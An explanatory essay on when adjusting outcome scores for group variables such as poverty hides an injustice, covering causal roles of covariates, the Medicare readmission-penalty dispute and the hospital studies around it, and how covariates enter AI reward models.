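# Which variables should a learned objective adjust for when adjustment makes an injustice look normal?

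## What does it mean to adjust a score, and how can that hide an injustice?

Analysts adjust scores to compare performance fairly. They compare how well a hospital's patients or a school's pupils did with what one would expect of similar people. Health agencies use adjusted scores to publish comparisons of hospitals and to set bonuses and penalties. Adjustment protects those who take on hard cases. But if a group does badly because others treat it unjustly, adjusting for membership of that group makes the bad outcome the expected one, and the score no longer reflects the injustice.

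An outcome metric, such as a death rate or an average exam result, turns what happened to people into a number. An evaluator is a person, statistical model or AI system that judges performance. Developers train a reward model, usually on human preferences, to score an AI system's outputs. Each of these supplies a scoring rule, which is a learned objective when someone estimates it from data and then uses it to train, rank, pay or select. The evaluated party is the hospital, surgeon, school or AI system being judged.

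### The formula

Write Y for the outcome of one case and X for its covariates, meaning facts about the case or person other than the outcome itself, such as age or diagnosis. The adjusted score of an evaluated party is an average over its cases:

score = average of [ Y − E(Y | X) ]

E(Y | X) is the expected outcome, which is the average among all cases with the same X, whichever party handled them. In *Risk Adjustment for Socioeconomic Status or Other Sociodemographic Factors*, the National Quality Forum (2014), an American body that endorses measures of healthcare quality, described the purpose of adjustment as finding out how hospitals would compare if they all had the same mix of patients.

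Its example is a hospital's death rate. Nationally, 2% of patients with low or average severity of illness die and 3% of severe cases do, which makes 2.2% overall. At one hospital, 26 of 1,000 patients die, four more than expected at the national rate. But 600 of its patients are severe cases, compared with 200 in a typical thousand. With that mix, we would expect 8 deaths among the milder cases and 18 among the severe ones, or 26 in all. The hospital is exactly average once severity is taken into account, although its raw death rate made it look worse.

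Adding a group variable Z, such as poverty or race, to X changes the expected outcome to E(Y | X, Z) and shifts a party's score by the average of E(Y | X) − E(Y | X, Z) over its cases. If a party mostly serves a group with poor outcomes, its expected outcome falls and its score rises by the same amount. Many health measures divide observed by expected outcomes instead of subtracting, but the effect is the same. The National Quality Forum's *Developing and Testing Risk Adjustment Models for Social and Functional Status-Related Risk* (2022) explains that adding a social risk factor (a circumstance such as poverty that predicts worse outcomes) often raises the expected number of complications. This lowers the ratio of observed to expected complications and makes the hospital look better.

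Across the whole population, each group's average of Y − E(Y | X, Z) is zero by construction, because the expectation is calculated from that group's own record. This is true however large the gap is and whatever caused it.

Suppose two equal-sized groups, A and B, average 80 and 60 on an outcome where higher is better, and B does worse only because hospitals serve it badly. A scores +10 and B scores −10 relative to the common mean of 70. If we score each group against its own mean instead, both score 0, though nothing has improved. The table adds two variations, one in which hospitals treat B even worse and one in which they treat it as well as A.

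| Average outcome (A, B) | Score against the common mean (A, B) | Score against own group mean (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 60 | +10, −10 | 0, 0 |
| 80, 40 | +20, −20 | 0, 0 |
| 80, 80 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Hospitals still have some reason to improve after adjustment. Suppose one small hospital treats only group B and raises its patients' results from 60 to 65 while other hospitals' results stay the same. It gains five points against either baseline. But adjustment removes the ten-point shortfall, and with it any penalty, warning or inspection that depends on a score below zero. And if every hospital improves group B's results at once and analysts then re-estimate the expectation, no hospital's adjusted score rises. The National Quality Forum recommended periodic re-estimation so that the effect of adjustment would fade as gaps narrow. That is sensible for fair comparison, but if the gap widens,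 re-estimation lowers the expectation for group B as its results fall.

### Confounders, mediators and proxies

The severity example and the A and B example use the same arithmetic. With severity, subtracting the expectation clears a hospital of a false charge. With group B, it erases a true one. What differs is the reason the covariate predicts the outcome, and a small causal diagram helps here, with each arrow running from a cause to its effect:

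- poverty → hospital attended
- poverty → recovery
- poverty → care received
- poverty → postcode
- hospital attended → care received → recovery

Suppose we want to learn what the hospital contributes to recovery. Poverty is then a confounder because it affects both which hospital people go to and how well they recover. Care received is a mediator, the variable through which the hospital affects recovery. Postcode is a proxy because it carries information about poverty but causes nothing in this diagram.

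The textbook rule for judging the hospital is to adjust for confounders but not for mediators. The National Quality Forum gave hand-washing as an example of what not to adjust for. Hand-washing is one way a hospital keeps its infection rate low, so adjusting for it removes part of the difference in quality that the rate is meant to measure. The Forum argued that this objection does not apply to social factors, because a hospital cannot change a patient's income or education.

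That argument shows that poverty does not mediate the hospital's effect, but it does not rule out the arrow from poverty to care received, which is also in the Forum's diagram. Poor patients may recover slowly because they have bad housing or because hospital staff give them less attention. The hospital causes only the second problem, but a single adjustment for poverty can absorb the effects of both. Researchers have tried to separate such routes by estimating path-specific effects, the parts of an influence that travel along chosen arrows.

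Deciding whether to adjust for a variable is harder when it is a proxy for another. In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) discuss postcodes in tests for racial bias. Residential segregation makes a postcode partly a proxy for race, which is a reason to leave it out, but it may be worth keeping because it may also carry information that is legitimately relevant to the decision. Race is similarly ambiguous in medical data. In its 2022 guidance, the National Quality Forum listed income, environment, access to good care and discrimination among the things a race variable can reflect, and noted that how much each contributes is often unknown.

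More data will not settle which role a variable plays. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) shows this for the simplest case. To measure either confounding or mediation, analysts add a third variable and see how much the relation between the other two changes. Because the calculation is the same, only a view about what causes what distinguishes confounding from mediation.

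*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) describes two scenarios that can be illustrated with loans. In the first, repayment depends partly on group membership, and the best predictor adjusts an applicant's financial record up or down by group. In the second, repayment depends only on wealth, which differs between groups, and the best predictor is wealth. The first predictor looks like profiling and the second like ordinary banking, but group, repayment and predictor have exactly the same joint distribution in both scenarios, so no test that uses only those three quantities can tell the scenarios apart. Access to the underlying features hardly helps, because wealth equals the financial record plus the group adjustment, and the data fit both scenarios until someone specifies what each column means.

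*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) finds the same ambiguity in university admissions, where identical figures can arise whether gender affects the decision directly or only through the applicant's choice of department. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, add that statistical measures could not distinguish such mechanisms even with unlimited data. For hospital data, the missing information has to come from outside the dataset, from people who know how patients reach the hospital and what happens to them there.

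### Forecasting, judging and setting a norm

Which variables belong in a score depends on what the score is for, so even a correct causal diagram is not enough to choose them. A score can forecast an outcome, judge the party being evaluated, or set a norm for what is acceptable. A nurse deciding whom to phone after discharge needs a forecast, which should include poverty if poverty predicts trouble. A regulator judging the hospital wants to adjust away only what the hospital did not cause. Someone setting a norm asks how patients ought to fare, and the fact that poor patients usually fare worse is no reason to set a lower standard for them.

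Specialists in child growth have separate words for two of these jobs. A growth reference describes how a particular population of children grows, while a growth standard prescribes how children should grow. *Challenges in Use of Adolescent Anthropometry for Understanding the Burden of Malnutrition* quotes a 1995 World Health Organization (WHO) expert committee, which wrote that a standard "embraces the notion of a norm or desirable target". The WHO later based its standard for under-fives on children in six countries who had enough food, good health and no evident social constraint on growth.

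The choice of growth chart can determine whether children are classed as stunted, meaning too short for their age by a fixed statistical cut-off. *Use of WHO Growth Standards Rather Than Locally Specific Linear Growth Curves* (Finaret and Taylor-Forde, 2025) discusses the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of South America. None of the Tsimane children were stunted according to a curve that researchers drew from Tsimane children, but a substantial share were according to the WHO standard. Half of Tsimane children had hookworm. The local curve adjusts height in the same way as the own-mean column of the table above.

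*Should a single growth standard be used to judge the nutritional status* argues against a single worldwide standard, though it grants that one chart simplifies comparison and policy. Much of the disagreement is about why some populations are shorter than others. If the reasons were unconnected with deprivation, a universal chart would label healthy children as ill. But if children are shorter because of worms and poor food, a local chart would classify many of them as healthy when they are deprived.

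Statisticians know that the word "expected" can be confusing. The National Quality Forum stressed that it means average or typical for a given mix of patients, and does not imply that the average is morally acceptable. That definition is right, but a programme that penalises only outcomes that are worse than expected uses a prediction as a standard, whatever its statisticians meant by the word. The Forum itself said that value judgements enter through the design of such programmes.

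AI evaluators can also confuse predicting an outcome with deciding what it should be. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, gave six language models 697 scenarios, each with two candidates who had identical qualifications but different demographic profiles. They asked which candidate was likely to get the better outcome and, separately, which should. Their main measure is how much more often a model treats the pair equally when deciding than when forecasting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored +0.55 and +0.52, so they usually kept the two questions apart. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, or about zero without the instruction to pick one candidate. A model that treats the candidates equally in both answers may look fair as a judge but be poor at forecasting outcomes in a world that discriminates. An evaluator that presents a forecast of discrimination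 as a recommendation is more worrying.

### Two opposite errors

Adjusting a score for the wrong variables, or failing to adjust for the right ones, produces one of two errors. The first, as in the A and B example, is normalizing inequity, which means treating the worse outcome of an unjustly disadvantaged group as expected, so that the gap disappears from the score. The second is blaming an evaluated party for something it did not cause, as when we judge the hospital with many severe cases by its raw death rate.

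Both have close counterparts in the statistics of discrimination. Jung and colleagues illustrate omitted-variable bias with a lender who considers payment history. If that history correlates with race and is missing from the researcher's data, the analysis can suggest discrimination where there is none. Included-variable bias, a term they take from the legal scholar Ian Ayres, is the opposite error, in which controlling for a variable hides discrimination. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began to require a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out most of its Black employees. The US Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) that the requirement had little to do with job performance and was unlawful. A regression that controlled for diplomas would probably have shown a smaller racial gap, because the diploma rule was how the exclusion worked. Redlining, the practice of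 refusing mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, is a starker case, because controlling for neighbourhood makes the discrimination disappear from the results.

Their remedy is to use every covariate to estimate the one thing the decision should be based on, and then to control for that estimate alone. They tried it on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2008 and 2011. Among people with the same estimated chance of carrying a weapon, officers searched Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white ones, and the disparity was substantially larger than in an ordinary regression with all the covariates. The method needs a target that is not itself the product of injustice. If the target were group B's outcome of 60, which bad service produced, controlling for the predicted outcome would hide that injustice.

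A practical test for whether to adjust a hospital's or doctor's score is how much of the outcome they control. In *Quality Measures and Sociodemographic Risk Factors*, Fiscella, Burstin and Nerenz (2014) contrast infections from central lines, the tubes that staff place in large veins, with blood-sugar control in diabetes. The infections depend largely on hospital procedure, so adjusting for poverty would only excuse bad practice. Blood-sugar control also depends on what patients can afford and what their neighbourhoods offer, so without adjustment doctors may score worse because of their patients' circumstances. Most measures probably fall between these two, which is why the dispute over American hospital measures centred on whether adjusting wrongly or failing to adjust does more harm.

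### Where covariates enter a reward model

A reward model has the same choice of variables to make, though nobody subtracts an expected outcome. Developers show people two answers to a prompt x, record which one they prefer, and fit a reward function r so that

P(answer 1 preferred | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, answer 1) − r(x, answer 2)]))

The probability is a logistic function of the difference in rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The developers then train the AI system to produce answers with high reward.

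*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways covariates can enter r. An attribute-blind model receives only the prompt and the answer, though the prompt may reveal who is asking. An attribute-aware model also receives demographic facts from annotations or a classifier. In a third design, a language model infers those facts from the prompt and passes them to the reward function.

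Choi and colleagues also distinguish sensitive attributes, such as gender, which should not influence the result, from unrestricted attributes, which may. For example, a teaching chatbot may suit its explanation to a pupil's age. One of their fairness conditions compares sensitive groups only among cases with the same unrestricted attribute. Within those cases, the reward model must be equally likely, on average, to rank the human-preferred answer higher for each group. The paper names education as another possible unrestricted attribute. Suppose a reward model matches the preferences of people with little schooling less reliably, and one racial group has had less schooling because its schools were worse. The model can meet the condition while serving that group worse overall. Adjusting for education would hide this disparity, as adjusting for the diploma would have in a *Griggs* regression.

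## Why did adjusting hospital quality measures for poverty become a dispute?

Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, cuts its payments to hospitals whose patients are readmitted soon after discharge more often than expected. Congress created these penalties in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, under the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program. Poor patients tend to be readmitted more often than others, so if the expected number of readmissions isn't adjusted for poverty, hospitals with many poor patients lose more money. The prospect of these losses turned a technical argument about adjustment into a public one.

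### How a readmission becomes a penalty

Medicare tracks unplanned readmissions within 30 days of six kinds of hospital stay: heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, coronary bypass surgery, and planned hip or knee replacement. Its statisticians estimate each patient's risk from age, medical history and other illnesses (Ready, 2017, *NQF*). They do not use income, housing or race.

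HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary of the current rules by an association of healthcare finance managers, sets out the calculation. For each condition, every hospital has an excess readmission ratio:

excess readmission ratio = predicted readmissions ÷ expected readmissions

The expected number is what an average hospital would have with the same patients. The predicted number is the hospital's own, estimated with a model that pulls small hospitals' results towards the average so that bad luck does not look like bad care.

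A hypothetical hospital has 55 predicted readmissions for heart failure and 50 expected, a ratio of 1.10. Most of its patients are poor, and adding poverty to the model would raise the expected number to 55. The ratio would fall to 1.00, although just as many patients came back. Supporters of adjustment would attribute the five extra readmissions to poverty, while opponents would suspect that the hospital caused at least some of them.

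In the programme's first years, any ratio above 1 counted as an excess. Medicare adds up what it paid the hospital for excess readmissions, divides by what it paid for all discharges, and cuts the hospital's base payments by that fraction, up to a limit of 3%. A hospital whose excess readmissions account for 5% of its payments therefore loses 3%. The cut applies to base payments for all the hospital's Medicare patients, not only those with the six conditions.

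### The rule against adjustment

Hospital quality measures deliberately left out poverty. The National Quality Forum had a policy against adjusting for social factors, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, followed it. *Quality Measures and Sociodemographic Risk Factors* dates the policy to 2006, while *Risk Adjustment for Socioeconomic Status or Other Sociodemographic Factors*, a memo by Forum staff (Burstin and Pace, 2014), dates its wording to 2008. Under the policy, developers were not to adjust for characteristics such as race or socioeconomic status, because patients may receive worse care on account of them. Developers were instead to stratify, or give separate results for each group.

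According to Burstin and Pace, the Forum based the wording on assumptions about "masking" disparities, mainly racial and ethnic ones, and did not check it against the statistical theory of adjustment. The Forum also made exceptions, endorsing a death-rate measure for dialysis patients that adjusted for race and a patient survey that adjusted for education and language. Poverty stayed out of the adjustment, but developers generally did not specify stratified versions of their measures, and the programmes that used the measures did not publish the stratified scores that should have exposed the gap.

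Pressure on the policy grew as health programmes moved from checking what staff do, such as counselling smokers, to measuring what happens to patients, which depends more on life outside the hospital. The programmes also began to base payments on results. The National Quality Forum's *Risk Adjustment for Socioeconomic Status or Other Sociodemographic Factors* (2014) cites Joynt and Jha's finding that safety-net hospitals, which treat unusually large shares of poor patients, were more than twice as likely as other hospitals to incur high readmission penalties in the first year these were imposed.

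### What the 2014 panel proposed

The Department of Health and Human Services, to which CMS belongs, paid the Forum to review the policy. The Forum convened a panel of 26 people, including statisticians, specialists in health disparities, and representatives of consumers, healthcare purchasers and providers. Most wanted to end the ban and decide measure by measure whether to adjust.

Under the panel's proposal, a developer who wanted to adjust for a social factor would need both a conceptual link (a reasoned account of how the factor could affect the outcome) and empirical evidence that it does. The panel set no minimum strength for the association. It asked developers to choose social factors by the guidelines they already used for clinical ones, which required, for example, that a factor be present when care began and be hard for hospitals to manipulate.

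An earlier version also required that the factor's effect not run mainly through the quality of care. This would have ruled out adjustment in the case that worried critics most, where poor patients do badly because hospitals treat them badly. The National Quality Forum's *Final Expert Panel Responses to Comments* explains why the panel dropped this condition. A statistician and an epidemiologist had warned against focusing on causal pathways, and the panel's own statisticians agreed that the condition was unnecessary. They reasoned that a confounder distorts comparisons whatever path it acts through, and that developers would struggle to apply the condition.

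The final report kept the idea only as something to consider. The panel wrote that if hospitals everywhere consistently failed to screen homeless patients for high blood pressure, that could be reason enough not to adjust blood-pressure results for homelessness. But few cases are that clear, and the panel left the judgement to measure developers and the committees that review their work.

After hearing objections to its draft, the panel added safeguards. Anyone who adjusted a measure for a social factor would also have to supply instructions for scoring each social group separately, adjusting only for clinical facts. These stratified scores would show the gap between groups, but no payment would depend on it. For a transition period, developers would also supply a version of the overall score without the social adjustment, to show what difference it made. A standing committee would watch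 for lowered expectations and report every year for at least five years. The panel warned that many hospitals would have too few patients in each group for reliable scores, and that nobody should use the stratified results to compare hospitals.

### The case against adjustment

When the National Quality Forum published the draft in March 2014, its staff wrote that "a very small minority" of the panel wanted to keep the ban on adjustment (National Quality Forum, 2014). These members feared that adjustment would mask disparities or amount to accepting different standards for different patients. Burstin and Pace counted 158 organisations and individuals who commented, of whom 143 supported the recommendations and seven, including CMS, opposed them.

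The count of comments is weaker evidence of the proposal's merits than it seems, because more than half of the commenters were hospitals and other provider organisations, whose scores stood to rise. Of these 83 providers, 81 were in favour. Among the groups that used the scores, none of the three purchasers, who pay for care, supported the change, and the four consumer groups split evenly.

The Consumer-Purchaser Alliance's *Draft Report on Risk Adjustment for Sociodemographic Factors* (2014), a letter from a coalition of consumer, employer and labour groups, argued at length against adjustment. The Alliance feared that adjustment "would obscure our ability to see differences in outcomes" between social groups, and warned of "accepting a different standard of care" for people in difficult circumstances. *Sociodemographic Risk Adjustment* (2014), the announcement of a policy meeting, quotes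 a blunter charge from other critics, that adjustment "codifies a soft bigotry of low expectations" and lets providers "off the hook".

The underlying disagreement was about what good care includes. The Alliance rejected "a cramped definition" under which staff do their job if they follow clinical standards inside the building. A hospital cannot raise a patient's income, but it can reduce the effect of a low income by prescribing cheap generic drugs, providing interpreters or following up after discharge. The Alliance pointed out that many safety-net providers were already achieving better results for patients in very hard circumstances. If most hospitals neglect such work, adjustment bases the expected results for poor patients on what those hospitals achieve, so the neglect does not count against them.

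Harlan Krumholz, a Yale cardiologist whose team helped develop Medicare's readmission measures, took the same side. He told Ready that many hospitals with poor patients do well on readmissions. When such hospitals do badly, he said, their patients may be getting less attention or less help with the move home.

The Alliance accepted that penalties might take money from providers who needed it, or make them reluctant to treat poor patients, but it regarded these as problems of "payment policy, not measurement methodology". It proposed keeping the measures unchanged and changing how Medicare used them, for instance by comparing similar hospitals with one another or rewarding those that did best for disadvantaged patients.

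### The case for adjustment

Most of the panel thought the ban was hurting the people it was supposed to protect. In the words of the March memo, it was "unintentionally weakening the network of providers that serve disadvantaged populations". The panel described a downward spiral in which penalties take money from safety-net hospitals, which then have less to spend on care and get worse results. The panel quoted a doctor, David Satin, who wrote that expecting equal results from clinics with mainly poor patients is "effectively asking for more, and in some cases, impossibly more".

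People also objected to the public rankings. A patient choosing a hospital wants to know where someone like them would do best, and a score that partly reflects other patients' poverty can lead them to choose the wrong one. Changing the penalties would not correct the rankings, so the panel did not accept that payment was the whole problem.

Supporters also feared that doctors and hospitals would protect their scores by avoiding poor patients. ACAP, a trade association of 56 non-profit safety-net health plans, told the Forum that its members had already encountered physician practices that wanted to do this. Commins (2014), in *NQF Wants Risk-Adjusted Outcomes, Costs, Payments*, reported that Steven Lipstein, chief executive of the St. Louis hospital group BJC HealthCare, called the evidence that outcomes differ between rich and poor "indisputable". A coalition of St. Louis employers was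 among the seven opponents.

The panel answered the charge of lower standards by reworking its severity example, replacing severity with income. In the new version, 2% of better-off patients and 3% of poor patients die nationally. The panel compared two hospitals with the same large share of poor patients. One matches the national rate for both groups, while at the other 3.5% of the poor patients die. After adjustment for income, their overall rates are 2.2% and 2.45%, so the hospital that does worse by its poor patients still looks worse. But the adjustment treats the national difference between 2% and 3% as a given, and that difference was what the critics were complaining about.

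The panel also called "masking disparities" a misnomer because the existing scores did not show disparities. The panel was right, since a hospital's overall death rate does not show how poor patients fared compared with others. But an unadjusted score keeps a financial reason for hospitals to bring poor patients' results up to everyone else's, and opponents of adjustment had more to lose from weakening that incentive than from making disparities less visible.

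Neither side could prove the harm it predicted. The panel found studies of financial damage to safety-net providers, but none that directly assessed harm to patients under the ban on adjustment. It also found no body of evidence that adjustment would lower standards. It therefore based its recommendation on measurement theory, which can justify adjusting for a confounder but cannot predict how hospital managers will react.

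### A trial that changed few measures

In July 2014 the National Quality Forum's board suspended the ban on adjusting quality measures for social factors for a trial, which ran from April 2015 to April 2017. *Evaluation of the NQF Trial Period for Risk Adjustment* (2017) reports that 93 of the 303 measures reviewed were outcome measures with some form of risk adjustment, and 65 of those had a conceptual basis for social adjustment. Developers submitted only 21 measures that included a social factor, and the Forum had endorsed or was about to endorse 17 of them.

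Most measures that dropped out of consideration for social adjustment did so at the empirical test. For 43 measures, developers found a statistically significant social effect but reported that including it did not meaningfully change hospitals' results or improve the model. The measures that received social adjustment included asthma admission rates, adjusted for neighbourhood poverty, and a hospice survey, adjusted for education and language, according to the National Quality Forum's *NQF-Endorsed Measures Adjusted for Social Risk* (2017).

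Reviewers had to reconsider 17 admission and readmission measures. They accepted a conceptual basis for adjusting 16 of them but kept the measures unadjusted after seeing the data. John Bulger, who co-chaired the readmissions committee, told Ready that this did not mean social circumstances were unimportant, only that "it didn't make a discernable difference" in the measures as tested.

Imprecise data may explain part of that result. Developers often had to rely on insurance status or neighbourhood averages, which only roughly indicate a particular patient's circumstances. A weak effect for these proxies does not show that poverty itself has a weak effect. The Forum's committee wrote that the issue was "not resolved", and the Forum completed a second trial, with CMS funding, in 2021.

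### Congress chooses peer groups

Congress had already required CMS to take account of patients' poverty in the readmission penalties through the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, seven months before the Forum reported on its trial. Since fiscal 2019, which began in October 2018, CMS has sorted hospitals into five peer groups by the share of their Medicare inpatients who also have Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Each hospital's benchmark is now the median ratio of its group.

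The hypothetical hospital above would keep its ratio of 1.10, but if the median in its group were 1.04, only the 0.06 above the median would count towards a penalty. This is close to what the Consumer-Purchaser Alliance had asked for, since it changes the payment rule and not the measure. The published ratio could still mislead patients.

Peer grouping also sets different standards more openly than adjustment does. In the panel's example, where higher scores are better, a hospital scoring 62% falls below the 65% average of a middle group, while one scoring 59% is above the 55% average of the poorest group. The panel also quoted a commenter who warned that if a peer group consists of hospitals that lack the money for good care, a hospital can beat its peers even though its patients would have done better at a hospital outside the group. Adjusting for each patient's own poverty is less prone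 to this problem because it can use comparisons between poor and better-off patients within the same hospital.

### The penalties in fiscal 2027

CMS issued its final rule for fiscal 2027 on July 31, 2026. HFMA describes the peer groups, the use of dual eligibility and the 3% limit as still in force, and reports no changes to them.

The penalties that took effect on October 1 apply to 2,334 hospitals (80%), up from 2,304 (78%) the year before, according to CMS data reported in *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026). So many hospitals are penalised because excess readmissions for any one of the six conditions can be enough. Most of the cuts are far below the limit. Before the final figures came out, CMS estimated that the cuts would amount to 0.48% of payments to the penalised hospitals.

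These are also the first penalties to use data on patients in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. At the same time, CMS shortened the period it examines from three years to two, so the rise from 78% to 80% does not by itself show that hospitals are doing worse.

Sepsis will join the six conditions in fiscal 2030, after two years of confidential trial reports to hospitals. HFMA lists adjustments to the sepsis measure for age, other illnesses, frailty and several clinical signs of severity, but none for poverty. Any allowance for poor patients will therefore again have to come from the peer groups.

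## Does adjustment hide poor care, or only remove differences in who is treated?

Critics of adjusting readmission rates for poverty feared that it would excuse hospitals for treating poor patients badly. Ashish Jha, a physician and health policy researcher at Harvard, at first shared that fear. In *Patient outcomes* (2014), Jha describes a homeless veteran with diabetes who left Jha's hospital after careful treatment. Staff had simplified his medicines, booked a clinic appointment and phoned him at his shelter. Ten days later he returned with kidney failure and said that someone had stolen his medicines. Jha thought the hospital should be held accountable for that readmission. Alan Zaslavsky, a Harvard statistician, thought cases like this were the reason to adjust, and convinced Jha that adjustment need not reward bad care.

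### Two hospitals, three explanations

Jha compares hospital A, which has many poor patients, with hospital B, which has few. Patients return to A more often, for one of three reasons. In the table, half of A's patients and a tenth of B's are poor. The overall return rates of 20% and 25% come from Jha, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Why A has more readmissions | A: poor, others, overall | B: poor, others, overall | Gap before adjustment | Gap after adjustment |
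|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is worse for everyone | 25%, 25%, 25% | 20%, 20%, 20% | 5 points | 5 points |
| A is worse for its poor patients only | 30%, 20%, 25% | 20%, 20%, 20% | 5 points | 5 points |
| Poor patients return more often everywhere | 30%, 20%, 25% | 30%, 20%, 21% | 4 points | 0 |

When hospital A is at fault, whether towards all its patients or only the poor ones, Jha assumes that 20% of both rich and poor patients return nationally. Adjusting for poverty then changes nothing, because the expected rate is 20% at both hospitals with or without adjustment. When poor patients return more often everywhere, the national rates are 30% for them and 20% for others. Adjustment then makes the expected rate 25% at A and 21% at B, which matches each hospital's actual rate. Adjustment changes the comparison only in this case, where A looked worse only because it had more poor patients.

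Jha recommends different figures for different purposes. Patients choosing a hospital need separate results for people like them, because raw rates could send poor patients to hospital B for no benefit, perhaps at a higher price. Jha wants adjusted rates for penalties but prefers unadjusted rates for pushing hospitals to improve, because hospital A's patients do fare worse. The disputed programme's readmission penalty is supposed to both charge hospitals fairly and push them to improve, so the two recommendations conflict.

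### Comparing patients at the same hospital

The table takes the national rates for poor and other patients as known. In practice analysts estimate them from hospital records, including those of hospitals that give bad care. A simple model for patient i at hospital h is

Y_ih = α_h + βX_ih + γZ_ih + error

Y is 1 if the patient returns within 30 days and 0 otherwise. X stands for clinical covariates such as age and other illnesses, and Z is 1 if the patient is poor. The poverty coefficient γ is the extra chance that a poor patient returns, compared with an equally ill patient at the same hospital. The hospital term α_h is what the hospital adds for all its patients, and it is the thing a regulator wants to judge. (Medicare uses a logistic version, but the reasoning carries over.)

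Suppose analysts leave out the hospital terms and fit a single α for the whole country. Differences in quality between hospitals then leak into any covariate that goes with them. Setting clinical differences aside, the estimated poverty coefficient becomes

γ + (average α_h among poor patients − average α_h among other patients)

If half the country's hospitals are like A in the table's first row, worse for everyone, and half are like B, then five in six poor patients attend an A-type hospital, and 24.2% of poor patients return. Only five in fourteen other patients attend one, and 21.8% of other patients return. The estimated coefficient on poverty is therefore 2.4 points, although poverty makes no difference inside any hospital. Adjusting for poverty shrinks the gap between A and B from 5 points to 4, so the error removes a fifth of A's bad care from the score.

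The 2.4 points are a between-unit effect, an outcome gap that arises because the two groups attend different hospitals. Analysts can exclude it by giving each hospital its own term, called a fixed effect, which compares poor patients only with other patients at the same hospital. Anything a hospital does to all its patients then cancels out. In the example, 25% of each group return at A-type hospitals and 20% of each return at B-type ones, so this within-unit estimate is zero even though the hospital types still differ by 5 points.

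Medicare's models are hierarchical, meaning they treat the hospital terms as random draws from a common distribution. A poverty coefficient from such a model combines comparisons within hospitals and between hospitals, and gives more weight to those within hospitals when hospitals are large.

Fixed effects have limits too. They need hospitals that treat both groups. If A took only poor patients and B only better-off ones, no statistical method could separate the effect of poverty from the effect of the hospital. They also protect less well against bad care that falls on the poor alone. If half the country's hospitals were like A in the second row, worse only for their poor patients, the gap between poor and other patients would be 10 points inside A-type hospitals and zero inside B-type ones. The fixed-effects model would estimate a gap of 7.4 points, an average that gives A-type hospitals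 more weight because their patients are more evenly mixed. Adjustment would then cut the gap between A and B from 5 points to about 2.

The next table shows how much of the gap remains under each method when half of all hospitals resemble A. Under peer grouping, Medicare compares hospitals like A only with one another.

| Why A-type hospitals have more readmissions | No adjustment | Adjustment without hospital terms | Adjustment with hospital terms | Peer grouping |
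|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are worse for everyone | 5 | 4.0 | 5 | 0 |
| They are worse for poor patients only | 5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Poor patients return more often everywhere | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So Jha's reassurance about hospitals that fail their poor patients holds when those hospitals are exceptions, but it weakens as such failure becomes typical of safety-net hospitals.

### A failing that every hospital shares

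Poor patients might return more often everywhere because they have bad housing and nowhere safe to keep their medicines. Or hospitals everywhere might discharge them in a hurry and explain less. Suppose that circumstances account for 4 of the 10 extra points and hospital care for 6. Write q_h for the extra readmissions that hospital h causes among its own poor patients:

Y_ih = α_h + βX_ih + (γ + q_h)Z_ih + error

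A comparison within hospitals now estimates the effect of poverty (γ, 4 points) plus the average effect of neglect (q_h, 6 points), for a total of 10 points. Hospital terms do not separate the two effects, because the neglect happens within each hospital and affects only one group. After adjustment, A and B both score zero, as they would if poverty caused all 10 points.

A hospital that stopped neglecting patients would still do better than its expected rate. But the expected rate includes the 6 points that neglect adds at every other hospital, so those hospitals aren't penalized for them.

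Jha comes close to describing this situation when writing of care for homeless patients without family or friends, "None of us are very good at it", and concludes that Medicare should not single out the hospitals that provide most of this care. That is fair to the safety-net hospitals, but it does not address the failure that hospitals share. The National Academies' *Accounting for Social Risk Factors in Medicare Payment* (2017) states that without separate results for each group, an adjusted score does not make disparities apparent.

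### How far adjustment moves Medicare's scores

Bernheim, Parzynski and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of adjustment on real hospitals. Using Medicare's own method, they compared hospitals with high and low shares of poor patients, identifying poverty by Medicaid status or neighbourhood income. The two groups had similar readmission rates before the researchers added poverty to the model. Adding it changed rates at the hospitals with many poor patients by about 0.1%, and 3–4% fewer of those hospitals reached the penalty threshold. The researchers concluded that adjustment "does not change hospital results in meaningful ways".

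Three years later Joynt Maddox, Reidhead and colleagues (2019), in *Adjusting for social risk factors impacts performance and penalties*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They used claims for 2,952,605 Medicare patients with heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia between December 2012 and November 2015. Their social factors included poverty, disability, unstable housing and living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood. Before adjustment, safety-net hospitals had higher excess readmission ratios than the hospitals with the most affluent patients:

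| Condition | Safety-net hospitals | Most affluent hospitals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.020 | 0.986 | 0.034 |
| Pneumonia | 1.031 | 0.984 | 0.047 |
| Heart failure | 1.037 | 0.977 | 0.060 |

Adding the social factors halved these gaps. Over half the safety-net hospitals would have paid smaller penalties, and 4–7.5% would no longer have been penalized. Together they would have saved $17 million.

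The only outcome both teams report is the share of hospitals that escape a penalty, and the results are close, at 3–4% in one study and 4–7.5% in the other. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a large change. Bernheim and colleagues found that hospitals' results stayed much the same. Joynt Maddox and colleagues looked at the gap between rich and poor hospitals and at the money, which the 2016 study did not assess, as Henry Ford Health's *Readmission Penalties and Safety Net Hospitals* (2019) points out.

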